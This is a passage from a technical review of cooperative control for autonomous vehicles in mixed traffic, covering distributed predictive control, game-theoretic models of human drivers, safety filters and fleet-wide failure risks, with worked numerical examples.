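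Some of the 11.6% reflects the optimiser's search and not the greedy objective. The greedy AVs also had higher accelerations of their own than the AVs that considered everyone. A true minimum of the greedy objective could not be worse on its own measure than another solution that obeys the same limits, so the optimiser must have stopped at a local optimum. The fuel difference was only 2%.

Wang and colleagues went the other way and asked for as little information as possible. Their AV starts with ordinary cruise control and adds

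β × arctan(γ × gap × speed difference)

to the acceleration, where the speed difference is positive when the leader is faster. The car's own sensors provide both measurements. To choose β and γ, an algorithm simulates the AV, measures the squared difference between its speed and its leader's, and adjusts the two numbers for up to 300 rounds. A safety condition caps β so that the AV can't use up its gap during the simulated drive. The best β was the largest the cap allowed, 0.064, which limits the added acceleration to 0.1 m/s². The cap shrinks in proportion to the length of the drive, so the same proof would permit a controller only a tenth as strong on a trip ten times as long. Wang and colleagues describe the bound as conservative, because it assumes that the disturbance never lets up.

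They tested the controller in a line of 10 cars behind a leader that slowed from 21 to 18 m/s and then recovered. Compared with very unstable human drivers, it reduced speed variation by up to 47% and fuel use by up to 2.7%, with the largest reductions when all 10 cars were AVs. Compared with milder drivers, making all 10 cars AVs reduced speed variation by 18% and fuel use by 0.8%. An earlier controller from the same group performed slightly better but required the steady speed of the traffic as an input. FollowerStopper also needed this information, which came from an observer beside the track.

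The choice of objective helps explain why this controller needs so many AVs. An AV that matches its leader's speed perfectly has a gain of 1. It adds nothing to the wave, but it can't cancel the growth from the human drivers around it. To cancel that growth, its gain has to be well below 1, so the AV has to let its speed differ from its leader's and its gap vary.

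## Constraints between cars and distributed planning

When an AV keeps a gap open to absorb a wave, another car can enter that gap. If two AVs in the next lane both plan to move into it, neither can determine from its own plan alone whether the move is safe. This is a coupled constraint, meaning that the moves open to one car depend on the moves of others, as in Di and Shi's sets Sᵢ and Aᵢ.

### Two cars and one gap

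Suppose traffic moves at 20 m/s, every car is 5 metres long, and cars must keep a 1-second spacing, which is 20 metres at that speed. An AV that changes lanes needs 20 metres in front, 5 for itself and 20 behind, or 45 metres in total. Two AVs need 20 + 5 + 20 + 5 + 20 = 70 metres. In a 50-metre gap, either AV can enter safely, but not both. Checking where the other cars are now doesn't reveal the conflict, because the gap is still empty when both AVs start to move over.

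A coupled reward, by contrast, changes how good a move is but leaves the move available. An AV whose reward counts the whole stream's fuel use can still brake hard if it gains enough by doing so. A penalty for crashing is also part of the reward, so other gains can outweigh it. If entering the gap saves 3 seconds and the crash penalty is 1,000 seconds, the AV does better on average by entering whenever the chance of a crash is below 0.3%. In the merge game with a penalty of 10, one equilibrium had both cars going at once in one case out of nine. A constraint rules out that outcome however much time it would save.

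Raising the penalty for crashes makes learning harder. If a policy crashes once in a million trips and the penalty for each crash is a million points, the average penalty is 1 point per trip but the standard deviation is 1,000. *Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Feedback Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Miao, 2020) cites a proof that a negative reward for accidents can't ensure safety, because the added variance keeps the learning algorithm from converging.

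Tests with better-designed penalties support the same conclusion. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) trained policies with three safety penalties on simulated maps of a roundabout and an intersection in Germany. On the map used for training, the policies hit other cars or lane edges between 0.05 and 0.86 times per kilometre, depending on the penalty. On the other map, even the best of the three had 0.59 collisions per kilometre.

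### Generalised Nash equilibrium

When each car has its own cost and the constraints are coupled, the usual solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium. This is a set of plans in which no car can lower its own cost by switching to another plan that the other cars' plans allow. If both AVs would gain by entering the 50-metre gap, there are two such equilibria, with a different AV entering in each.

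There can also be infinitely many equilibria. If the gap grows to 75 metres, both AVs fit with 5 metres to spare. Suppose each AV's cost is the square of how far its extra space falls short of its ideal, which is 5 metres for the front AV and 2.5 metres for the rear AV. If the front AV takes 4 metres, the rear AV can take only 1, and neither can lower its cost on its own. The same is true of every split in which the front AV takes between 2.5 and 5 metres and the rear AV takes the rest. If each AV assumes the split that suits it best, their plans use 7.5 metres when only 5 are available.

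The numbers are a rescaled version of an example in Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025), *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints*. According to the paper, researchers usually pick one equilibrium by requiring all cars to have the same multiplier for the same shared constraint. A car's multiplier is the rate at which its cost would fall if the shared limit were relaxed, here by adding space. Under this rule, the front AV gets 3.75 metres and the rear AV gets 1.25. Each is 1.25 metres short and has a multiplier of 2.5 per metre.

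According to Pustilnik and Borrelli, the equal-multiplier rule is so common that many papers use it without mentioning it. It can also give strange answers. In one of their examples, a racing car could help a teammate by staying still and blocking a rival. Under the rule, it moves forward and lets the rival advance, although staying still is also an equilibrium and would be better for the car. They propose giving the cars different weights, which act as levels of aggressiveness and select other equilibria.

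Any such rule works only among cars that follow it. *GTP-UDrive* (2024) computes an equilibrium between an AV and a human driver, assuming both are rational. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) also applies shared constraints to an AV and one other vehicle in mixed traffic. But a human driver hasn't agreed to any rule and may expect a different equilibrium. *ALGAMES* (2019) deals with this by recomputing the equilibrium as often as possible, so the AV can adapt when others depart from it.

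### Distributed model predictive control

A central planner could divide the spare 5 metres in one calculation. With distributed model predictive control (distributed MPC), the AVs arrive at a division by exchanging plans. A typical version works as follows:

1. Each AV predicts its own motion and that of the cars around it over the next few seconds. It chooses the plan with the lowest cost, including a price for its use of any shared resource, such as space.
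2. It sends the relevant part of this plan to the AVs with which it shares a constraint.
3. If the plans together break the constraint, the price rises. If they leave room unused, the price falls, though not below zero.
4. The AVs repeat these steps until their plans agree closely enough or time runs out.
5. Each AV carries out the first step of its plan. The whole process then starts again with new measurements.

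Suppose the estimate of the multiplier for the 75-metre gap starts at zero and rises each round by half the number of metres by which the requests exceed 5.

| Round | Price per metre | Front AV's request | Rear AV's request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.00 m | 2.50 m | 7.50 m |
| 2 | 1.25 | 4.38 m | 1.88 m | 6.25 m |
| 3 | 1.88 | 4.06 m | 1.56 m | 5.63 m |
| 4 | 2.19 | 3.91 m | 1.41 m | 5.31 m |
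| Limit | 2.50 | 3.75 m | 1.25 m | 5.00 m |

The requests approach the equal-multiplier split because both AVs face the same price. This split also has the lowest total cost, and the AVs find it without revealing their cost functions.

Prices work less well for choices that can't be divided. If two identical AVs are competing for the 50-metre gap, both request entry when the price is low and both stay out when it is high. They need a tie-breaking rule, such as priority for the car further ahead. The standard convergence proofs cover convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Merging isn't convex, because a car can acceptably enter the gap ahead of another car or behind it, but a plan halfway between the two would cause a collision.

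#### If the exchange stops early

After four rounds, the requests in the example still exceed the available space by 31 centimetres. In general, a price method is guaranteed to satisfy the shared constraint only once it converges. A designer who wants to stop early can compensate by holding some space back. If the AVs aimed for a total of 4.5 metres, their fourth-round requests would add up to 4.88 metres and fit.

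A lost message leaves an AV with an old version of its neighbour's plan. If the neighbour brakes at 5 m/s² instead of holding a steady speed as the old plan specified, the AV's estimate of its position is off by 10 centimetres after 0.2 seconds. After one second, the estimate is off by 2.5 metres in position and 5 m/s in speed. A short delay may do little harm, but a long interruption can make the shared plan useless. AVs can keep the last complete set of compatible plans until they agree on another, so that they don't depend on each new message. This protects them only if the old plans end safely and the human drivers behave as predicted.

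### Recorded driving instead of a driver model

MPC needs a prediction of how the human drivers will respond. An AV could use a car-following formula, but it would have to estimate the parameters for each driver. *DeeP-LCC* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) replaced the formula with recorded trajectories, an approach called data-driven predictive control.

Suppose an AV has two short recordings of the driver behind it, with all speeds measured relative to the average:

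| | AV's speed | Follower's speed before | Follower's speed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording A | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Recording B | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| 1.5 × A + 0.5 × B | +3 | +1 | +2 |

The follower is now at +1, and the AV is evaluating a speed of +3. The weighted sum in the last row matches both numbers, so the AV predicts that the follower will reach +2. This prediction doesn't require the rule behind the recordings, which is that this driver moves to the average of the two speeds.

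Willems' fundamental lemma justifies the method. It states that if a linear system is controllable and the recordings are varied enough, every possible trajectory is a weighted sum of recorded pieces. Among the weights that match the last second or so of driving, the controller picks those whose continuation best meets the control objective. Human drivers don't respond linearly and measurements contain noise, so the practical version allows small mismatches and penalises large weights.

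#### A distributed version

The original method needs recordings of the whole line of cars and one computer to process them. *Distributed data-driven predictive control for cooperatively smoothing mixed traffic flow* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2022) divides the line into groups, each with one AV and the human-driven cars between it and the next AV. Each AV keeps recordings of its own group. One kind of constraint links the groups, requiring the predicted speed of the last car in one group to equal the speed that the next AV assumes for the car ahead of it.

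In every round, neighbouring AVs exchange two lists of 50 numbers covering the next 2.5 seconds. The front AV's list combines its prediction with the current prices, and the rear AV's list contains the speeds it assumes. The alternating direction method of multipliers adjusts prices as in the gap example but also penalises the squared disagreement between the lists. Much of the arithmetic depends only on the recordings, so each AV can do it before the drive.

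Dividing the line into groups sharply reduces the data needed. By the paper's formulas, central control of a line of 100 cars with 20 AVs needs at least 5,669 consecutive samples, or nearly five minutes at 20 samples a second. All the cars would have to stay in order for that long. A group with one AV and seven human drivers needs 171 samples, or less than nine seconds. During the recording, the AV also has to vary its acceleration at random, by up to 1 m/s² in the simulations, and passengers might notice this.

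Wang, Lian and colleagues proved that the distributed and central problems have the same minimum cost if the traffic is linear and the data are noise-free. They then tested both on 15 simulated cars, including 5 AVs, with nonlinear drivers and noise. Over 100 sets of recordings, the distributed version's average cost was about 20% higher. They report the loss as 16.79% because they divide the difference by the larger cost. The distributed version took 0.017 seconds per step, compared with 1.27 seconds for the central version.

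Limiting the AVs to one round of messages raised the cost by 2.66%, and adding a delay of 0.2 seconds brought the increase to 3.44%. These small increases suggest the method is robust, but they may also mean that cooperation mattered little in this test. A controller with an exact model of the drivers but no cooperation between AVs had almost the same cost as the distributed method. The second AV in the line was already driving fairly smoothly, which left little for the others to coordinate. The tests didn't include lost messages. Wang, Lian and colleagues warn against ending the message exchange early when cars are close to colliding, and would leave those cases to automatic emergency braking.

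In a larger simulation, 100 cars followed a leader that braked hard for one second. Compared with all-human traffic, the method cut fuel use by 31.8% with 5% AVs and by only slightly more, 32.5%, with 20% AVs, although the waves died out faster with more AVs. These figures depend on the generous assumptions that the AVs knew the steady speed of the traffic in advance, every human-driven car reported its speed by radio, and nobody changed lanes.

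#### Computing times

The table compares computing times with the time between control decisions. The last three rows come from *Mitigating Traffic Oscillations in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025), whose own method uses a neural network to turn nonlinear driving into an approximately linear problem.

| Controller | Time between decisions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Central data-driven, 15 cars | 0.05 s | 1.27 s |
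| Distributed data-driven, 15 cars | 0.05 s | 0.017 s |
| Distributed data-driven, 100 cars with 20 AVs | 0.05 s | 0.069 s |
| MPC with a linear model | 0.12 s | 0.004 s |
| Data-driven (DeeP-LCC) | 0.12 s | 0.326 s |
| Neural network with a linear model | 0.12 s | 0.009 s |

With 20 AVs, the average computing time of Wang, Lian and colleagues' method was longer than the control step, though they describe the method as real-time. Better software could probably close that gap. Communication is a bigger obstacle because the method averages 8.7 rounds every 0.05 seconds, or about 174 exchanges a second. The researchers acknowledge that current commercial car radios can't exchange messages often enough, and suggest using 5G or limiting the method to one or two rounds.

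Central MPC with an explicit model can also be too slow. In *A Continuification Approach to CAV Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026), a conventional controller ran in real time for one AV but not for two or five.

In *Decentralized Robust Data-driven Predictive Control for Smoothing Mixed Traffic Flow* (2024), each AV treats its neighbours' influence as a disturbance of limited size and plans for the worst case, so the AVs don't exchange plans. In simulations, this method performed about as well as central control and took less time. It suits unreliable radio links better, as long as the disturbance stays within the assumed limit.

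Experiments with real people are harder to find than simulations. *Implementation and Experimental Validation of Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022) reports success with miniature cars on straight and circular tracks, but a car-following formula controlled the cars that represented human drivers. *Mixed Platoon Control under Noise and Attacks* (2024) includes a human in the loop.

Recordings also cover only the drivers and conditions present when they were made. Wang, Acedo Aguilar and Velez-Reyes object that data-driven controllers need a lot of real-world data and may be unreliable in traffic that differs from it. *Direct Data-driven Predictive Control* (2026) addresses differences between drivers by testing a controller that needs less computation on 576 combinations of simulated drivers, with time gaps from 0.5 to 2.9 seconds.

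### Control barrier functions

A plan or learned policy may still produce a dangerous action. A control barrier function can catch it just before the car carries it out. The designer defines a safety margin h, such as the distance to the car ahead minus a minimum gap, so that the car is safe when h is zero or more. At each step, the action must satisfy

next h ≥ (1 − λ) × current h

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2 and a margin of 10 metres, the next margin has to be at least 8 metres. A margin that starts positive can then shrink towards zero but never become negative. If the proposed acceleration breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest one that doesn't. The same filter can work with any planner.

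Han and Miao used such a filter beneath a learned policy that chose when to change lanes. They prove that the car stays safe if the filter can find an allowed action in every safe state. If it can't, their controller tries other manoeuvres and finally makes an emergency stop, which the proof does not cover.

#### Safe-RMM

*Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) combines learning, MPC and barrier functions in a system called Safe-RMM. A learned policy chooses a lane change or a throttle level for each AV. An MPC controller turns this choice into steering and acceleration, with barrier constraints that allow for a limited error in the measured positions and speeds of other vehicles.

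Safe-RMM was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator. At an intersection, three AVs met two human-driven cars, also simulated, that crossed their path at about 10 m/s. On a highway, three AVs followed three human-driven cars, one of which braked suddenly. Each scenario had 50 runs with accurate measurements and 50 with each of three kinds of measurement error. Safe-RMM had no collisions in the 400 runs. A learned policy without a safety filter crashed in 30 to 41 of every 50 runs.

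The system also had no collisions without its special training for measurement errors, so its safety seems to come from the controller rather than that training. But 400 runs without a crash are compatible with a rate of about one crash in 130 runs. The guarantee also requires the MPC problem to have a solution. It may not always have one, and Zhang and colleagues penalised the policy when it didn't.

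#### When the filter runs out of safe actions

A filter may have no solution because it checks only the next step, while a car needs many steps to stop. Suppose an AV approaches a stationary car at 20 m/s, can brake at up to 6 m/s² and decides ten times a second. It covers 2 metres per step and needs 33 metres to stop. With λ = 0.2, the filter lets the margin shrink by a fifth per step, so it requires no braking until the margin falls to 10 metres. Full braking from there still leaves the AV travelling at nearly 17 m/s when the margin runs out.

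A smaller λ makes the AV brake earlier. With λ = 0.03, it would start braking 67 metres away and never have to brake harder than it can, but 67 metres is twice the distance it needs to stop.

Xu and colleagues solved the problem with a filter that predicts what would happen if every car took its proposed action for one step and then braked fully along its route. The filter allows the actions only if all the cars would stop without breaking a margin. Full braking is then always a safe option at the next step, so the filter never runs out of safe actions, assuming the model of the cars is correct.

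#### When two filters conflict

Separate filters can each allow an action that is safe only if the other car holds back. For example, each AV's filter would let that AV enter the 50-metre gap if the filter assumed that the other AV was staying in its lane.

The whole-stop check has the same weakness if each AV runs it alone. Suppose two AVs approach a crossing and would stop 10 metres apart if both braked now. If each filter treats the other AV as braking, each AV may brake late enough to use all 10 metres, and together they would need 20. Giving each AV 5 metres solves the problem on a straight line, but cars are rectangles that turn, so two 5-metre allowances in slightly different directions can add up to a collision.

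In Xu and colleagues' method, both AVs measure their allowances along the same line, which each can calculate from one broadcast of positions, speeds and routes. The two shares must add up to one, and the car approaching the other gets more. By their formula, a car 20 metres behind another gets 84% of the allowance, because the car in front needs little of it.

The tests ran the filters on deliberately unsafe learned policies, with 16 AVs at the roundabout or 12 at the intersection. A run lost its guarantee if at some point full braking by all the cars would have broken a margin.

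| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to full braking per 1,000 car-steps | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | – |
| One step ahead, exact car shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 8.0 ms |
| One step ahead, best existing method | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 15.8 ms |
| Whole stop, half the allowance each | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 14.2 ms |
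| Whole stop, full braking for any unsafe action | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 12.3 ms |
| Whole stop, one central filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 80.6 ms |
| Whole stop, shares along a common line | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 12.6 ms |

Looking further ahead mattered more than describing the cars' shapes exactly. The distributed filter was as safe as the central one and much faster. With up to 50 cars, its average computing time was at most 8 milliseconds, because each AV considers only the cars it could reach before stopping. The central filter exceeded the 100-millisecond limit with 20 or more cars.

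The filter also helped the policies learn. After further training with the filter on and a penalty for each correction it made, the policies' collision rate with the filter off fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. No collisions occurred during that training.

Xu and colleagues then replaced all 1,264 drivers in recordings of the real roundabout with filtered AVs. The median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and there were no collisions. But the ride was about four times as jerky, and the AVs ignored the right of way. They were more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating car that was only 1.4 seconds away, compared with 3.9 seconds for human drivers. A human driving the circulating car might not have braked for them.

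### A human who brakes harder than assumed

The roundabout result shows what is possible when every car cooperates. Xu and colleagues assume that all the cars share their positions and routes without delay or lost messages, and they leave mixed traffic to future work. A human driver doesn't broadcast a route or agree to a share of the allowance, so the AV has to rely on an assumption about the worst the driver might do.

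Suppose an AV follows a human driver at 20 m/s with a gap of 12 metres. The AV needs half a second to react and can brake at 6 m/s². Its filter assumes that the driver can't brake any harder. If the driver brakes at 6 m/s², both cars need 33.3 metres to stop once they start braking. The AV travels another 10 metres while it reacts, so it stops 2 metres behind the driver.

If the driver brakes at 8 m/s² instead, the AV hits the car after about 2.4 seconds, at a relative speed of nearly 8 m/s. The filter's proof is still correct, but one of its assumptions was false. Han and Miao prove a version that tolerates disturbances, and Safe-RMM tolerates measurement errors, but both need a limit on the size of those disturbances or errors.

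Replanning doesn't fully solve this. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) describes a scheme in which AVs change their plans when a human-driven car departs from its predicted path by more than a set threshold. This works when the driver slows down gradually. In the example, the AV already brakes as hard as it can half a second after the driver does, so a new plan can't prevent the collision.

The AV could assume from the start that the driver ahead may brake at 8 m/s². It would then need a gap of about 20 metres to keep the same 2-metre reserve, which is close to the 1-second spacing. But a driver from the next lane may move into that gap. A 5-metre car would leave the AV with at most 15 metres, but the AV needs more than 18 to avoid hitting a driver who brakes at 8 m/s². Until the AV has slowed enough to restore its gap, no filter can guarantee that it will avoid a collision.

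## Human drivers and vehicles outside the designer's control

A safety filter relies on a limit on how hard people brake, and a wave-damping controller relies on a formula for how they follow the car ahead. The limit and the formula are both models of human drivers, and the choice of model affects what the AV does and what its designer can prove.

### Four models of one driver

Take the merge game again, this time between an AV and a human driver who arrive together. The AV's cost is 10 if both go, 0 if only the AV goes, 2 if only the human goes and 4 if both yield. The human's costs mirror these. The AV's best action depends on how the designer represents the human:

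| Model of the driver | Prediction | AV's cost if it goes | AV's cost if it yields | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Keeps going | 10 | 2 | Yield |
| Learned from data | Goes in 20% of similar merges | 2 | 3.6 | Go |
| Worst case | Does whatever is worst for the AV | 10 | 4 | Yield |
| Responding player | Makes the best reply to the AV's move | 0 | 2 | Go |

A fixed rule, such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) with some random noise, is the easiest driver model to analyse, and most stability results for local feedback depend on one. But a controller can exploit the rule's unrealistic features. Suppose an AV cuts in 5 metres ahead of an IDM driver while both are travelling at 20 m/s. With the German freeway parameter values, the driver brakes at 33 m/s², about four times as hard as a real car can. Unless the simulator limits braking, a policy trained with such drivers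 can learn that cutting in is harmless.

Adding noise to the rule doesn't make it behave much more like a human driver. If the noise changes ten times a second with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², it shifts the driver's speed by only about 0.13 m/s over two seconds, because most of it averages out. By comparison, a driver who looks away for two seconds while the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s² ends up going 6 m/s too fast.

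A model learned from recordings can capture more of this variety, but it is least reliable when the AV does something new. Rahmani and colleagues warn that such models learn which movements occur together without necessarily learning what causes them. If the AV departs from the recorded path, simulated drivers may fail to brake, or may yield when they shouldn't. The 20% in the table has this weakness. If the recorded drivers usually yielded because the merging car had already edged forward, the figure is of little use for predicting how drivers would respond to an AV that hangs back.

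Small errors also build up in a model that copies drivers' recorded actions. Di and Shi describe how such a model can drift from the lane centre into situations that the recordings barely cover, and then keep drifting. Estimating the reward that the drivers seem to be pursuing also works in new situations, but takes much more computation. For safety, the spread of reaction times matters more than the average. Rahmani and colleagues favour models in which a driver accumulates evidence before acting, because these reproduce the rare late reactions that determine crash risk.

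With a worst-case set, the designer specifies only what the driver could do. The AV can then guarantee safety against everything in the set, but it can't count on the driver's courtesy. The range of possible positions also grows quickly. If a driver travelling at 20 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s², that range spans 5.5 metres after one second and 22 metres after two. An AV that must avoid all of these positions may never merge in dense traffic.

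Di and Shi cite work that estimates a smaller set containing a driver's likely trajectories. A guarantee based on this set is only probabilistic, and it weakens as drivers are added. If each driver stays inside their set 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 30 drivers leaves their set is 26%.

### The AV as leader

The last row of the table treats the human as a player who responds to the AV. A common way to simplify this game is the leader-follower model, or Stackelberg game. The AV commits to a plan first and the human makes the best reply:

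human's reply to plan a: R(a) = the action h that minimises J_H(a, h)

AV's choice: the plan a that minimises J_AV(a, R(a))

Here J_H and J_AV are the human's and the AV's costs. For each candidate plan, the AV solves the human's optimization problem to predict the human's response, then computes its own cost given that response. It carries out the first step of the plan with the lowest cost, then repeats the process with new measurements.

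Unlike in ordinary prediction, the human's action changes with the AV's plan. If the AV goes, the human yields, because going would carry a penalty of 10 and yielding a penalty of 2. If the AV yields, the human goes. The AV therefore prefers to go, which gives it a penalty of 0 instead of 2. Di and Shi describe AVs whose reward includes a separate term for the influence the designer wants them to have on nearby drivers. In one such design, the AV nudges forward to claim the right of way.

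There is some evidence that people reason this way. Rahmani and colleagues cite a study of highway merging in which a game explained drivers' decisions better than a fixed threshold for an acceptable gap. But they point out that game models leave out distraction, confusion and rule-breaking, and that small changes in the assumed rewards can turn a yielding driver into an aggressive one.

Suppose that in the merge, the human fails to notice the AV and goes regardless with probability q. If a crash has a penalty of 10 and yielding has a penalty of 2, going now has an average penalty of 10q, so it is better than yielding only if q is below 20%. With a more realistic crash penalty of 1,000, q has to be below 0.2%, or one driver in 500. The leader-follower model is better suited to choosing between safe manoeuvres than to deciding whether a manoeuvre is safe.

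### Level-k reasoning

In the leader-follower model, the human always makes the best reply. Level-k models instead limit how many steps ahead people think. A level-0 driver ignores the other car and follows a simple habit, such as keeping a steady speed. A level-1 driver makes the best reply to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver to a level-1 driver, and so on.

At the merge, a level-0 human keeps going, so the AV should yield. A level-1 human yields because they expect the AV to keep going, so the AV should go. A level-2 human keeps going because they expect the AV to yield, so the AV should yield. The best action changes with each level, so it is important to estimate the level correctly.

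Di and Shi describe AVs that estimate each driver's level by comparing the driver's movements with what each level predicts. Suppose an AV starts with even odds that a driver is level 0 or level 1. The expected penalty is 5 for going and 3 for yielding, so the AV plans to yield. The driver then slows slightly, which a level-1 driver would do 60% of the time and a level-0 driver 15% of the time. This raises the probability of level 1 to 80%. The expected penalty is now 2 for going and 3.6 for yielding, so the AV goes. If the driver slowed for some other reason, that small change in speed would have misled the AV.

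### From one driver to dozens

If there is only one human driver, the AV has to work out only that driver's reply to each candidate plan. But if there are 30 who also react to each other, it has to solve a 30-player game for each plan. The number of possible joint replies grows exponentially with the number of drivers, just as the number of joint actions does for a central controller as vehicles are added.

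The problem is again easy in a single lane where people react only to the car ahead, because the AV can calculate each driver's reaction in turn, from front to back. It is harder when drivers in several lanes negotiate with each other, because calculating their reactions one at a time does not give the right answer in any order.

Researchers have mostly avoided this difficulty by reducing the number of human drivers they model as responding to the AV. Di and Shi describe one extension to several drivers that lets the AV influence only one of them and holds the others' actions fixed. Another approach merges all the drivers into a single "effective human" who moves first, with the AV reacting. A third plans in two layers, with a rough game over about five seconds and a detailed trajectory over half a second, but its tests had at most three vehicles. Rahmani and colleagues mention one of the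 faster approximate solvers, which computes equilibrium strategies in real time, but they still list the computation needed for games with many agents and long horizons as a significant problem.

Leader-follower games are harder to use with several AVs, because each AV would have to commit to a plan without knowing what the other leaders will commit to. When many AVs must be controlled, these games are therefore practical for local interactions. An AV can use one for the driver it is negotiating with at a merge and a simpler model for everyone else.

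### Do people drive as before around AVs?

Most studies assume that humans treat an AV like any other car. Di and Shi consider this reasonable if drivers can't recognise AVs, but roof sensors make robotaxis easy to spot. Drivers who recognise an AV could change how they drive in several ways, and the evidence differs for each.

The most direct evidence concerns following distance. Di and Shi report field experiments in which ten recruited drivers followed AVs. The researchers sorted the drivers by gap and speed into believers, sceptics and people whose driving didn't change. Ten drivers are too few to estimate how common each type is, but they show that a single correction for "humans near AVs" would be wrong. According to the trust research that Rahmani and colleagues review, the same driver may also follow an AV closely after seeing it drive smoothly, then keep an excessive distance after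 seeing it stop abruptly. Trust recovers slowly after a failure. Much of this research was done in driving simulators, where people risk nothing by following too closely.

The effect on following distance probably matters little for stop-and-go waves. At 10 m/s, shortening an IDM driver's time gap from 1.6 to 1.2 seconds raises their peak gain from 1.03 to 1.04. If only the driver directly behind each AV reacts, the other 19 in a group of 20 drive as before. The shorter gap matters more for safety, because it leaves that driver 4 metres less to stop in.

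Researchers can now use large trajectory datasets to measure such differences instead of assuming them. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted the IDM separately to each of the four leader-follower pairings of humans and AVs, and let the parameters vary with local traffic conditions. They criticise the common practice of borrowing parameters from other datasets, because an apparent difference between humans and AVs may then come from the road or the fitting method.

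Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, found that two human drivers, or two AVs, can differ from each other more than the average human driver differs from the average AV. But their human data came from 40 drivers on an 800-metre test ring, while their "AVs" were cars using adaptive cruise control in real traffic, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from the setting.

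Drivers who cut into the larger gaps ahead of AVs could do more damage to wave damping, but there is little evidence on this. Stern and colleagues warned about it, but their ring had only one lane, and Lyu and colleagues' study also excludes lane changes. By a rough calculation, a car that cuts in at 20 m/s takes up 5 metres and needs a 20-metre spacing behind it, so the AV falls back 25 metres, or 1.25 seconds. Even 20 cut-ins on a 20-kilometre trip would add only 25 seconds to a journey of nearly 17 minutes. Losing the gap matters more than the delay, because if a car enters it just before a wave arrives, the AV has to brake like everyone else.

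#### What drivers may learn

Some researchers expect people to take more risks as they learn that AVs will avoid hitting them. Di and Shi call this a moral hazard and note in their 2020 survey that there were too few AVs on the road to test it. The trajectory study doesn't settle it either, because its recordings of one car following another are too short to show how a person's driving changes over months.

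The merge game suggests that drivers could learn quickly. Suppose a driver starts out thinking that an AV is equally likely to go or yield, as if they had already seen it do each once. The driver yields, because the average cost is 5 for going and 3 for yielding. After two encounters in which the AV yields, the driver's estimate of the probability that it will yield rises to 75%. The average cost is now 2.5 for going and 3.5 for yielding, so the driver goes from then on.

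At first this helps the AV, because its cost falls from 4, when both cars waited, to 2. It becomes dangerous if the designer later makes the software more assertive, because the driver still expects the AV to yield and both cars go. A driver model fitted before an update may be wrong after it, even if no driver has changed. Designers should therefore test a new policy with drivers who have adapted to the old one.

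### AVs from other companies

The designer's cars also meet AVs that other companies control. In 2025, Waymo dominated the American robotaxi market, and Baidu, WeRide and Pony.AI dominated the Chinese one. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled that year to 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities. It cites estimates of 700,000 to 3 million robotaxis by 2035, still concentrated in 40 to 80 cities. Encounters between rival fleets may therefore become common in those cities long before they do elsewhere.

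On highways, most of the other automated cars are likely to be privately owned. The agency estimates that around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 could control both their steering and speed under a driver's supervision. Zhao and Yu note that an outside observer often can't tell whether a car has such a system, whether it is on, or which mode it is in.

Other companies' policies are also secret, so a designer has to infer them from observed driving. Di and Shi caution that human-driven cars collected most public "AV datasets". In 2020 they knew of only two public datasets, from Waymo and Lyft, that recorded how driverless cars themselves moved among other road users. The Waymo dataset had 1,000 clips of about 20 seconds each, or less than six hours in total. A neural network trained on it predicted a Waymo car's next acceleration from the previous ten frames. Cars in one fleet should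 be easier to model than people because they all run the same software, but a software update can make the model obsolete overnight.

These cars do not necessarily help traffic. In Lyu and colleagues' simulations, AVs reduced traffic flow at low speeds and increased it at medium and high speeds. In most conditions, cars with an AV's following behaviour were also more likely than human drivers to amplify slow disturbances. When AVs were clustered together, the amplification built up along the line and produced persistent waves. This agrees with the field tests of commercial cruise control.

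Rival AVs also have no common reward, and each owner may prefer that the other company's cars make the sacrifices. Nor do they have agreed messages, so the exchange of plans in distributed model predictive control (MPC) stops at the edge of each fleet. Suppose two rival AVs meet at the merge, each with its own model of the other:

| Model in the first AV | Model in the second AV | Result | Cost to each |
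|---|---|---|---|
| The other car will respond to me | The other car will respond to me | Both go | 10 |
| The other car will do its worst | The other car will do its worst | Both yield | 4 |
| The other car will respond to me | The other car will do its worst | First goes, second yields | 0 and 2 |

The outcome is worst when both AVs act as leaders, even though each one's plan would work well with a human who responds as predicted. More capable planning doesn't solve this, because the two cars need compatible assumptions. A right-of-way rule would provide those assumptions at a merge. A rule for smoothing traffic waves is harder to write into law, so an AV would probably do best to treat the rival's car as another driver whose gain it has to offset.

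### When a whole fleet fails

Cars that run the same software are easier to coordinate, but they can also fail together. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and each has a 1% chance of stalling in any given hour. If they stall independently, about 8 stall in a typical hour, and more than 20 stall in fewer than one hour in 10,000. If instead a shared fault stalls all of them in 1% of hours, the average is the same, but the city occasionally has 800 blocked lanes at once.

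In wave damping, too, distributed control removes the central computer but doesn't protect against an error shared by every AV. Suppose there is one AV for every 20 human drivers, and each AV's gain of 0.38 is just low enough to cancel their amplification. If a fault raises one AV's gain to 0.5, a ripple grows by about a third as it passes that AV's group and doesn't grow further in the groups behind. If an update raises every AV's gain to 0.5, the ripple is four times as large after five groups.

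#### The San Francisco power cut

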